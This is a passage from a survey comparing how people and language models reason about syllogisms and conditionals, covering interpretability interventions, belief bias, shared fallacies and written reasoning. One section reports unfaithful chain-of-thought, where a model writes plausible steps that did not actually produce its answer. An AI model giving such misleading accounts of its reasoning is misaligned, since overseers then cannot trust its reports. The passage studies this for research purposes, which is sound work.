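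Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any neural network that solves it. This holds if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping between the network's states and the algorithm's variables can be. The other main conditions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, that for each possible output, each layer has a state that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

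Under the first two conditions, a complicated mapping can perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network. If a layer's activity still identifies the whole input, the mapping can compute from it the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the mapping can select new activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences about two people, like those about Mary and John, and an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With flexible mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they contained no procedure to find.

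One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. The same experiments give this some support. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the simple mappings became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction in general, because a network might represent some variables in more complicated ways.

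Simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation on two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The algorithm had a variable for whether to carry a one. 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The mapping produced such changes, but removing the activity the mapping relied on only lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%.

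They attribute this to two unrelated directions in the model's activity. Activity along one differs between sums with and without a carry, and the other changes the answer by ten when an experimenter changes the activity along it. The mapping combined the two, although the model does not use them together. The small loss is good evidence that success on interchange interventions is not enough, but it is not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal.

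A better reply is to test the mapping on cases that were not used to find it. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible mappings failed when the test sentences contained new names. Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation in the minimal sense is easy to achieve, and even that every network may implement every algorithm that solves its task. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. For the chain from A to C, a mapping found with letters should therefore also work with words.

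This seems the right standard for comparing models with rules. A rule applies to an open-ended range of contents, so a mapping that works only on the examples used to find it does not support the claim that a reasoner has the rule. The objection has less force against the circuit studies of syllogisms and implications, which swapped the output of whole attention heads and trained no mapping. But those studies seldom state an algorithm precisely enough for an intervention to contradict it.

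### Could suppressing B be a way of chaining?

A valid procedure could include lowering B's score, even though that step doesn't look like an inference. Suppose a reasoner collects every term that A leads to, then strikes out each term that leads to another. In the syllogism, the reasoner would collect B and C, then strike out B because it leads to C, leaving only C. With the extra premise "All C are D", the reasoner would strike out B and C and leave D.

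Suppressing the middle term B only selects the conclusion that connects A and C, and does not make that conclusion valid. A rule-based reasoner has to make the same selection, because after PSYCOP derives "All A are C", its working memory still contains "All A are B". A suppression head could therefore be the part of a rule-based system that selects which valid conclusion to report.

The circuit in GPT-2 Medium would work this way only if it raised C's score because B connects C to A, not just because C occurs only once or comes after "are". It would also have to lower B's score because B leads to C, not just because B occurs twice. The same parts would have to do this for any terms, and swapping the activity that represents the connection would have to change the answer as the procedure predicts.

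Parts of the circuit would suit such a procedure. Head 11.10 works at the position of C and attends to the second B, the subject of the premise about C. It could add information at C's position indicating that this premise begins with a term from earlier in the text. If the heads that copy C to the end selected it because of that information, the model would be using the link between the premises. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

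Even then, the mark would not be specific enough for a rule about "all", because the induction heads that supply head 11.10 respond to repetition, and B is repeated just as much when the first premise is "No A are B". A more capable model might have heads that produce the mark only when the premises connect the terms. In that model, suppressing B and chaining from A to C could be two descriptions of the same process.

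## Whether people and models make the same errors

Language models, like people, tend to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. People and models also share some errors unrelated to belief. Whether these shared errors show that they reason alike depends on how closely the errors match and what else could cause them.

### Belief bias in models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three kinds of problem to people and five language models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. All five are now several generations old.

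The easiest problems gave a premise such as "If puddles are bigger than seas" and two possible continuations. "Seas are smaller than puddles" follows from the premise, while "seas are bigger than puddles" is true in the real world but contradicts it. People and models usually chose the continuation that followed from the premise, whatever the content.

Content mattered much more for syllogisms. People and all five models judged validity more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. The models were less confident on problems that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers controlled for content and accuracy.

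The third task was Wason's card problem, in which participants choose the cards that could show a claim to be false. Both people and models did better with a familiar rule, such as "if they are drinking alcohol, then they must be 21 or older", than with an arbitrary one, though the advantage was only marginally significant in two of the models. People's most common error was to choose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models made this error less often than people did, and more often chose a card on which the "if" part was false, such as one for a person drinking soda. Under another scoring method, some models' mistakes looked more like people's, so part of this difference may come from the method.

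Lampinen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. This fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' description of human experts as systematically applying abstract rules.

Among newer models, belief bias ranges from severe to almost absent. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, their accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and 46.9 in the worst.

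The larger gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 "conflicting" ones. A model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 78% of the agreeing arguments and 26% of the conflicting ones, so it would show a belief bias of 52 points without responding to belief. The result for the best models is more reliable, since they got nearly everything right.

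Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 pairs of premises, using ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half had conclusions that are true in the real world, which they call plausible, and half had false ones. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats", for example, is valid but implausible. If A is a model's accuracy on a group of arguments, the content effect (CE) is:

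CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

A model scores 1 if it judges arguments entirely by plausibility, and 0 if it ignores plausibility or always answers "invalid". The table gives the percentage of arguments accepted as valid by two of the ten models, with and without an instruction to reason in writing first. The top row shows the human results that Evans and his colleagues published in 1983, scored with the same formula.

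| Reasoner | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1983) | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | 97 | 61 | 9 | 3 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 95 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 0.014 |

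Written reasoning nearly removed the content effect in these two models. Across all ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with written reasoning. Written reasoning barely changed the effect in Qwen3-32B, where it was already small, at about 0.06.

Unlike the single score, the table shows that belief affected people more when the argument was invalid, but affected Qwen3-14B much more when the argument was valid (36 points, compared with 6 for invalid arguments). People typically erred by accepting an invalid argument for a conclusion they believed, while the model typically erred by rejecting a valid argument for a false conclusion. Without written reasoning, nine of the ten models showed a larger effect on valid arguments, and the tenth showed equal effects on both.

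This comparison is limited because the people and the models judged different syllogisms, and because differences between percentages are hard to compare when some are close to 0 or 100. Three of the five older models that Lampinen and colleagues tested also showed a pattern closer to the human one. Still, the mental-model explanation does not account for the bias in these newer models. It holds that people stop looking for counterexamples once they reach a believable conclusion, which predicts a larger effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones.

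### "Valid" and "plausible" inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also searched the models' activations for the cause of the bias. They recorded the residual stream just before each answer and averaged it separately for the arguments a model called valid and those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction for plausibility the same way, by asking the models whether conclusions were true or false without showing any premises.

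The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.53 to 0.64 in the two models in the table (another passage of the paper gives 0.48 as the lower end). As controls, the researchers found directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one term was broader than another. These had cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

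They then used the directions to change the models' answers, a technique called steering. They added a direction to a model's activity when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". In nine of the ten models, steering with the plausibility direction in some late layers reversed more than three quarters of validity judgments. Steering with the validity direction also changed judgments of whether a statement was true.

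Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity when judging plausibility from its average when judging validity, then added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activity as it judged arguments. This made Qwen2.5-32B's mistakes depend less on belief, reducing the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

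The steering results are good evidence that the two judgments share something that affects the answer. But similar directions are not enough to produce the bias. When models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect was far smaller, even though the directions were about as similar as when they didn't.

It is also unclear how early validity and plausibility become mixed. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activity immediately before the answer, and steering worked only in late layers, so a model could compute validity separately in earlier layers and mix it with plausibility only when choosing its answer. The shared direction might also partly represent approval, since "valid" and "true" both express it. The controls make a general tendency to give positive answers a less likely explanation, but neither involved judging whether a statement or argument was correct.

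### Fallacies that do not depend on belief

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested four sizes of PaLM 2 on syllogisms. They used 30 sets of terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so belief cannot explain the mistakes. They compared the models' answers with those of 139 people who had responded to all 64 pairs of premises in an earlier experiment.

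On the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75%. The two largest models were more accurate than people, although the very largest did slightly worse than the next one down. The results for individual forms were less uniform:

| Premises | Valid conclusion | People | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some B are A; no B are C | Some A are not C | Barely above chance | Two of the larger models did much better |
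| No A are B; all B are C | Some C are not A | 3% correct | Very low accuracy at every size |

For the second pair, most people concluded that no A are C. That doesn't follow, because some As could be Cs without being Bs. Eisape and colleagues call a case like this a fallacy because people agree on one wrong answer instead of giving several different ones. The three clearest human fallacies also stood out in the PaLM 2 models, and larger models resembled people more closely in this respect. All four models also showed the figural effect, the tendency for the order of terms in the premises to determine their order in the conclusion. The effect was somewhat stronger in the models than in people.

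The models differed sharply from people on the other 37 pairs, where nothing follows. People are reluctant to answer "nothing follows", but the models hardly ever gave that answer, so their accuracy on these pairs was close to zero. They could give it when asked in a different way, which suggests that the prompt was partly responsible for the low accuracy.

Eisape and colleagues also compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates the mental model theory. The larger PaLM 2 models answered more like versions of mReasoner that often search for counterexamples, even when the researchers considered only wrong answers. But the researchers left out of this analysis the 37 pairs where finding a counterexample would most often lead to "nothing follows". They did not test whether a theory based on rules or probability heuristics would fit the models better.

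Since 2023, studies have tested a broader range of fallacies. In one experiment, people were told that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. They were also told that Sally has a king. When asked whether Mary has an ace, 60% answered yes. This doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if John has a queen and another player has a jack. According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the first answer, so they reject the second too soon.

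Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used this theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. The problems concerned invented subjects, such as whether "cosmic dust is transmuting", so they were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were the predicted fallacies, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Reversing the order of the premises reduced the fallacies in many models, an effect psychologists have also found in people.

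These results suggest that as models become more capable, their mistakes can become more human-like without the models becoming more logical. But Richardson and colleagues compared the models' answers with a theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems, and they make no claim about what causes the mistakes.

### Learning a rule from examples

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), at Brown University, compared people and models on a task where participants have to discover a rule rather than follow one. Their paper, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, appeared in the *Journal of Memory and Language* in 2026. They used data from people who had learned the meaning of invented words such as "wudsy". Participants saw small sets of shapes that differed in size and colour, guessed which were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. The meaning might be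 "circle or blue", or it might depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". There were 112 rules, each with about 75 objects to label and data from about 22 people.

The study compared the language models mainly with a symbolic program that has built-in logical operators such as "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". The program combines these operators into possible rules and uses probability to select the rule that best explains the examples so far. Before this study, such programs matched human learning on the task better than any other kind of model.

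In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues gave ten language models written descriptions of the shapes. On rules that needed only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects correctly, compared with 93.2% for people. On the other rules, its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 79.2% for people.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state its rule. On the simpler rules, 96% of its labels agreed with its stated rule, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the symbolic program. GPT-4 often combined features of the examples it had seen. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", its final rule was "small blue circle". None of its final rules used "all" or "some", and none was equivalent to a true rule that needed those words.

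The third experiment gives the best evidence of a match with people. Loo and colleagues further trained Gemma-7B on people's responses, since the symbolic program's settings had also been fitted to human data. On new lists of objects, Gemma's predictions then accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, a significantly better fit than the symbolic program's. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it became more accurate, but its predictions accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. The closer fit therefore came from learning how people respond, including their mistakes, and not just the rules.

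The fourth experiment left 20 rules out of the training to check that Gemma had not simply memorised how people treat each rule. The fit was about as good on those rules, which combined familiar concepts in new ways, as on the rules used in training. But training did not help with rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, concepts that appeared in none of the 112 rules.

Loo and colleagues conclude that the language model is probably not just another implementation of the symbolic program. That seems right, because the two make different predictions. But people may still have built-in logical operators. They might share the program's operators but search for rules differently, and Loo and colleagues accept that their results do not settle this. The task also concerns how people form a rule from examples, whereas mental logic is about how they draw conclusions from premises.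 The language model's better fit than this program therefore does not show that it would fit people better than PSYCOP.

### A network trained on people's answers

A much smaller network can also reproduce people's mistakes about syllogisms. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) trains the network on the percentages of people who gave each of the nine possible answers to the 64 pairs of premises, using data pooled by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. The network has a very simple pathway called intuition, with 165 adjustable parameters, and another called deliberation, which has 470 and combines the outputs of five small units.

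Anthony repeatedly trained the network on about four fifths of the syllogisms and tested it on the rest. The intuition pathway's predictions correlated at 0.727 with people's answers and the deliberation pathway's at 0.815, a significant difference. The deliberation pathway improved most on the intuition pathway in predicting when people would say that nothing follows. In a separate run, removing the most important of the five units reduced the deliberation pathway's correlation from 0.85 to 0.26, while removing one of the others made no difference.

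The experiment doesn't show that the pathways work as their names suggest. As Anthony acknowledges, deliberation doesn't receive the output of intuition, so it cannot check or correct a first answer, and it has no procedure for finding counterexamples. Deliberation's advantage over a plain network with a single pathway, which reached a correlation of 0.711, was not statistically significant because the plain network's results varied so much between tests.

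The experiment shows that a network with neither inference rules nor mental models built in can predict people's answers to syllogisms it has not seen, so a good fit to human answers is weak evidence for either theory. But the network learned from people's answers to other syllogisms, so its mistakes resemble theirs by design.

### What a shared error can prove

Large language models also learn from people, though less directly. Training a model to predict human language rewards it for imitating human thought, as Jake Russin, a Brown researcher who did not take part in the rule-learning study, points out in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026). Human-like behaviour could therefore reflect either imitation or principles that people and models share.

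Lampinen and colleagues describe two ways belief bias could arise. Models might copy bad inferences from their training text, or people and models might both learn to rely on belief because it usually helps. Most arguments people meet concern familiar situations, and most text a model has to predict is believable. Bertolazzi and colleagues similarly suggest that valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments for false conclusions.

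Testing models on new problems does not rule out copying, because a model could learn a general habit from human text and apply it to an unfamiliar topic such as cosmic dust. Cases where models outperform people do not rule it out either, since a model could copy some habits and not others. Networks that resemble people without having learned from human writing would be better evidence against copying.

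In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers on the same rule-learning task, varying how diverse and how repetitive the examples were. People and networks responded very similarly, both when applying the rule to new cases and when recalling old ones. The networks learned from the task's own examples, so they had no human answers to imitate. The experiment tested how training affects learning, and did not test belief bias or syllogistic fallacies.

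Even if copying could be ruled out, a shared error would not show that people and models share a process. A system that applies rules perfectly can have a belief bias if believability also affects its answer. Suppose a system checks each argument with flawless rules and adds 2 to a score if the argument is valid or subtracts 2 if it is not. It then adds 1 if the conclusion is believable or subtracts 1 if it is not. The total is the difference between the logits of "valid" and "invalid":

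| Argument | Score from rules | Score from belief | Total | Chance of answering "valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | +2 | +1 | +3 | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | +2 | −1 | +1 | 73% |
| Invalid, believable | −2 | +1 | −1 | 27% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −2 | −1 | −3 | 5% |

This invented system has a content effect of 0.22, about the same as Qwen3-14B's, although its rules are always correct. Steering would also work on it, because adding enough to the score from belief would reverse its validity judgments without changing the rules.

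Belief could also affect a rule-based system before it applies its rules. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a program that translates syllogisms into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, which determines their validity from form alone. But if the program mistranslated premises that seemed absurd, it would make more mistakes on unbelievable arguments. Defenders of mental logic similarly attribute people's errors to how people read the premises.

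A reasoner might lack valid rules and still show no belief bias. Chater and Oaksford's heuristics ignore what the terms mean, so a reasoner using them would make the same mistakes whether the terms were cigarettes, millionaires or letters of the alphabet. The near absence of belief bias in the best models is therefore not evidence that they apply rules of inference.

Errors that people and models share can help test a particular explanation of those errors. Some psychologists have attributed the figural effect to the order in which information enters working memory. A transformer can attend to both premises each time it generates a word, so this explanation does not obviously apply to PaLM 2. Either the effect has different causes in people and models, or it has a shared cause, such as the way sentences usually continue a topic, and working memory is not needed to explain it.

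## Whether written reasoning is the fairer comparison with people

People usually take more than one step to work out whether several premises support a conclusion, and they may write the steps down. Most circuit studies, however, examine how a model chooses a single token. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) object that earlier work, including studies by Kim and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, concentrated on simple inputs and outputs, whereas models in ordinary use often write out many steps before they answer.

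Writing out its reasoning changes what a model can compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. For example, the small model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained followed one connection per layer. Once a model has written an intermediate conclusion, it can use it as input and apply all its layers to the next step. Writing things down helps people in a similar way, because working memory holds only a few intermediate results. Written reasoning also greatly reduced belief bias in some of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

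The objection has less force for easy inferences, because people draw those immediately too. *How logical reasoning mediates the relation between lexical quality and reading comprehension* describes modus ponens as automatic and nearly effortless. It cites an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues that used masked priming, in which people are shown something too briefly to notice it. Someone who answers "all A are C" at a glance writes no more steps than GPT-2 Medium does, so it is reasonable to compare the model's circuit with a quick human answer.

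However, speed does not show that people apply a rule. *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* describes an alternative, mental model theory, in which people understand "if A then B" by first imagining a case with both A and B. When they learn that A is true, they can conclude B from the case they already have in mind. Modus tollens takes longer because they have to think of possibilities they had left out.

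### Circuits at work in a written deduction

Nguyen and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and phi-4. Each problem listed 8 to 18 facts and rules about letters, and worked examples showed the models how to write a deduction in a compact notation.

In a smaller invented problem, A and F are true. Rule 1 is "if A then C", rule 2 is "if C and F then E", and rule 3 is "if F then G". The question is whether E is true. One correct answer is "C follows from A by rule 1, G follows from F by rule 3, and E follows from C and F by rule 2".

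The researchers recorded how much probability the models gave to each token of the correct deduction, and called a token uncertain if its probability was below 0.8. Three kinds of decision accounted for most of the uncertainty:

| Decision | In the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a premise | Start from A or from F | Which letters are known, which rules they satisfy, and the order of search in the worked examples |
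| Stopping or adding a premise | After writing F, go on to a rule or add C | Whether the next rule needs F alone or F and C together |
| Choosing a rule | With F alone, write "rule 3" | Which rule has an "if" part that matches |

The letter of the conclusion is not one of the three. After writing "from A, by rule 1", a model only has to find rule 1 and copy the letter that follows "then". So the models' predictions were mostly confident at the step that modus ponens licenses, and uncertain about which premises and rule to use. Nguyen and colleagues went on to map the circuits for those choices. These circuits show little about how the model gets from a chosen rule to its conclusion, a gap that the work of Hong and colleagues also left.

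To find the heads involved, the researchers used activation patching, changing the part of the prompt that determined a decision, such as one of the facts. In Llama, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. Among the heads that made the choices, those that matched a rule's conditions came before those that selected a premise or a rule.

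Another comparison changed the search order in the worked examples. Some attention heads carried information about that order to the point where the model chose its next premise, so a model can pick up a procedure from examples and follow it. Picking up a procedure this way is different from already having it, and people solving such problems usually get no worked examples.

Nguyen and colleagues then set the output of the most important heads, about 3% of those in each model, to zero. On the letter problems, Qwen3-8B had written about 65% of the steps correctly and Llama about 50%, but without these heads all four models fell to nearly zero. Removing a random 3% of heads did much less damage. On two public logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% and 29.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve with two and three possible answers respectively. The models still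 wrote in the right format, but their deductions no longer made sense.

The effect on general knowledge, measured with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, is less clear. Removing the heads for any one decision did about as much harm as removing random heads. Removing all three groups together did substantially more, although the paper's introduction calls the loss slight. So these heads, like most of the heads in the syllogism circuit, are probably not specific to deduction. The experiment also tested only whether the heads are necessary, not whether they are sufficient.

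### Strategies that people and models write down

A written deduction can also be compared directly with what people write. In 2002, Van der Henst, Yang and Johnson-Laird, in *Strategies in sentential reasoning*, identified five strategies that people use. In one experiment, people thought aloud, with pencil and paper, about 12 problems on coloured marbles. A typical problem states that there is a blue marble if and only if there is a white one, that there is either a white marble or a red one but not both, and that there is a red marble if and only if there is a pink one. Does it follow that if there is a blue marble, there is a pink one? (It doesn't, because blue brings white, white excludes red, and without red there is no pink.)

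In *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, Mondorf and Plank (2024) gave the same problems to five language models, all far weaker than current ones. Each model answered every problem five times, and two annotators labelled the strategies in all 300 answers. The table shows each strategy's percentage of all strategies used, omitting one rare strategy.

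| Strategy | What the reasoner does | People | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Draws one diagram of all the possibilities | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | Links "if" statements end to end | 25 | 47 | 11 | 17 |
| Supposition | Assumes a marble is there and follows the consequences | 21 | 42 | 38 | 55 |
| Compound | Combines two premises, then combines the result with another | 19 | 3 | 38 | 9 |
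| Symbolic | Uses logical notation or a truth table | 0 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

The strategy people used most never appeared in the models' answers. Mondorf and Plank think pencil and paper encouraged people to draw, which these models could not do. The other differences are harder to explain this way, since the models also differed a good deal from one another.

People always reached the right answer, though their reasoning was not always sound. The models were right 40% to 57% of the time, about what guessing would give, and their reasoning was sound in at most 32% of answers. The correlation between correct answers and sound reasoning was only 0.45.

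The models made two mistakes that people also make. To prove that there is either a pink marble or a black one but not both, they often showed only that if there is a pink marble, there isn't a black one, which leaves open the possibility that there is neither. They also sometimes inferred "if not A then not B" from "if A then B".

None of this shows whether the language models use inference rules, because the same strategies don't show whether people do. Van der Henst and colleagues explain all five strategies by mental models, even though following a supposition resembles PSYCOP's proof about the printer and a chain of "if" statements resembles repeated modus ponens. If both theories can account for what a person writes, similar writing from a language model is weak evidence for either.

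### Where textbook and everyday logic part

Newer reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, make far fewer mistakes on simple deductions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, asked which standard these models follow when textbook logic and everyday judgment disagree. They wrote 200 problems of ten forms and tested four reasoning models and, for comparison, three other models told to reason step by step. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that agreed with everyday judgment, as a range from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

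| Example | Valid in textbook logic? | Acceptable in everyday reasoning? | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100 | 99–100 |
| It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. | No | No | 100 | 81–100 |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 3–23 | 25–67 |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes | 12–40 | 48–93 |

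The reasoning models mostly gave the textbook answer, so their low scores do not mean that they reasoned badly. In one problem, the premise was that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, and the models had to decide whether it follows that if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. A Qwen reasoning model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", noted that "not P" is true, and answered yes. That is correct in classical logic, where an "if" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, but few people would accept the inference. In its written reasoning, at least, this model comes closer than most people do to the systematic rule use that Kim and colleagues attribute to experts.

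Much of the difference comes from which standard a model applies by default. When Ozeki and colleagues asked for strict formal logic, two of the three other models gave the textbook answer on 92% and 98% of the problems where the two standards give different answers. When the researchers asked for everyday judgments, the reasoning models gave the everyday answer on 49% to 76% of these problems. Instructions therefore shifted the models' answers in both directions, but more easily toward the textbook answer.

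The everyday answers came from the literature on logic and from expert annotators, and Ozeki and colleagues did not test them on people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compares how 313 people and 25 models interpret the word "if" in four languages. In one problem, Mary has said that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50 euros. Paul has not mowed it, and the question is whether he got the money. In textbook logic the answer is open, since he could have earned it some other way. On problems like this, people answered "no" over 88% of the time.

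The models tended to apply one reading of "if" throughout, whereas people changed their reading with the sentence. Twelve of the models kept to the textbook meaning, and another eight treated every "if" as "if and only if", even in "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven". In 57% of cases, people took that kind of sentence to mean that the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry.

Morosi and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning were neither more nor less human-like than other models. Ozeki and colleagues found a difference, and their study was a better test of the training's effect because two of their reasoning models each shared a base model with a model not trained for reasoning. But this gives only two pairs to compare, and the two studies used different problems.

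A defender of mental logic could accept all these results, since a reasoning model might use the same rules as people and differ only in how it interprets "if" and "or".

### When the written steps did not produce the answer

A model can write "by modus ponens, E" because proofs in its training text are written that way, even though some other process has already determined E. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two extreme cases that can produce the same flawless text. In stepwise reasoning, the next step depends only on the step the model has just written, while in skip-step reasoning it depends only on the original question.

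Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether it is a stepwise or a skip-step reasoner. Suppose A is true, and the rules are "if A then C", "if C then E" and "if D then G". The model writes "A, so C", and an experimenter replaces this with "A, so D". A stepwise reasoner continues to G, while a skip-step reasoner still answers E. This is a kind of interchange intervention, performed on the text instead of inside the network.

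Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large experiment of this type, mostly on Gemma-2-9B. They took problems that the model had solved correctly, altered one written step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, altering a number or an operation led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. On harder arithmetic problems with many steps, similar changes did so 64.5% of the time. The written steps mattered much more on problems that were hard for the model.

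A DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was misled less often. Its error rates after such changes ranged from 3% to 17% across three benchmarks, compared with 4% to 41% for Gemma. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

Jia and Mu point out that their method tests whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation. A model may ignore an altered step even though it had accurately described what it worked out internally, or it may follow the altered step through heuristics missing from the text. Evidence of a mismatch between text and computation has to come from inside the network. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic's circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model sometimes wrote plausible steps to support a given answer. The researchers could see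 this in their map of the model's features, but not in the text.

For easy syllogisms, a rule the model writes down is poor evidence of how it got its answer. Written steps are more informative on hard problems, where later steps often depend on earlier ones, but the text still does not show how the network produced each step.

### What a checked proof certifies

Computer-checked proofs are the clearest case of writing that follows rules. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a format in which a model first thinks freely and then writes a list of small steps. Each step identifies its premises, the inference rule it applies and a single conclusion, written in the notation of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The format makes the list transparent, but the free thinking comes before the list,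 and checking the list reveals nothing about the network activity that produced either. The paper's claim goes further than this, to say that the format makes the model's decision process transparent.

The same is true of the much longer mathematical proofs that AI systems wrote in Lean in 2026. Lean's checker certifies that every step of a finished proof follows the rules, however the system found the proof. Given enough time, a program that submitted random lists of steps until the checker accepted one would also produce a valid proof. Its search would not resemble modus ponens, because only the checker would be applying the rules.

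## Tests that could tell rules from heuristics

Different kinds of process can produce the same right answer, familiar mistake or flawless written proof. Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed, when they disagreed about whether people use abstract rules at all or reason from remembered examples. In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding.

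### Eight criteria for rule use

The table lists the criteria, with evidence from people and a test that researchers could run on a language model.

| Criterion | People, mainly on modus ponens | Counterpart in models |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar material is as easy as familiar material | People can apply it to terms they don't understand | Use words that seldom occur together in training text |
| Abstract material is as easy as concrete material | Almost everyone accepts it with letters and numbers | Compare letters with words |
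| Learners overextend the rule to exceptions | Modus ponens has no exceptions | See whether a half-trained model also chains through "no" |
| Each extra rule makes a problem harder | Rated difficulty rises with the number of steps | Lengthen the chain from A to C |
| Using a rule makes its next use easier | Known for rules about permission and obligation | Put a solved problem of the same form in the prompt |
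| People mention the rule when thinking aloud | People write down many of the intermediate conclusions that the theory predicts | Ask the model to state its rule |
| Training on the abstract rule helps with particular problems | Most people have little room to improve | Train on letters, test on words |
| Training in one subject helps equally in another | Most people have little room to improve | Train on one subject, test on others |

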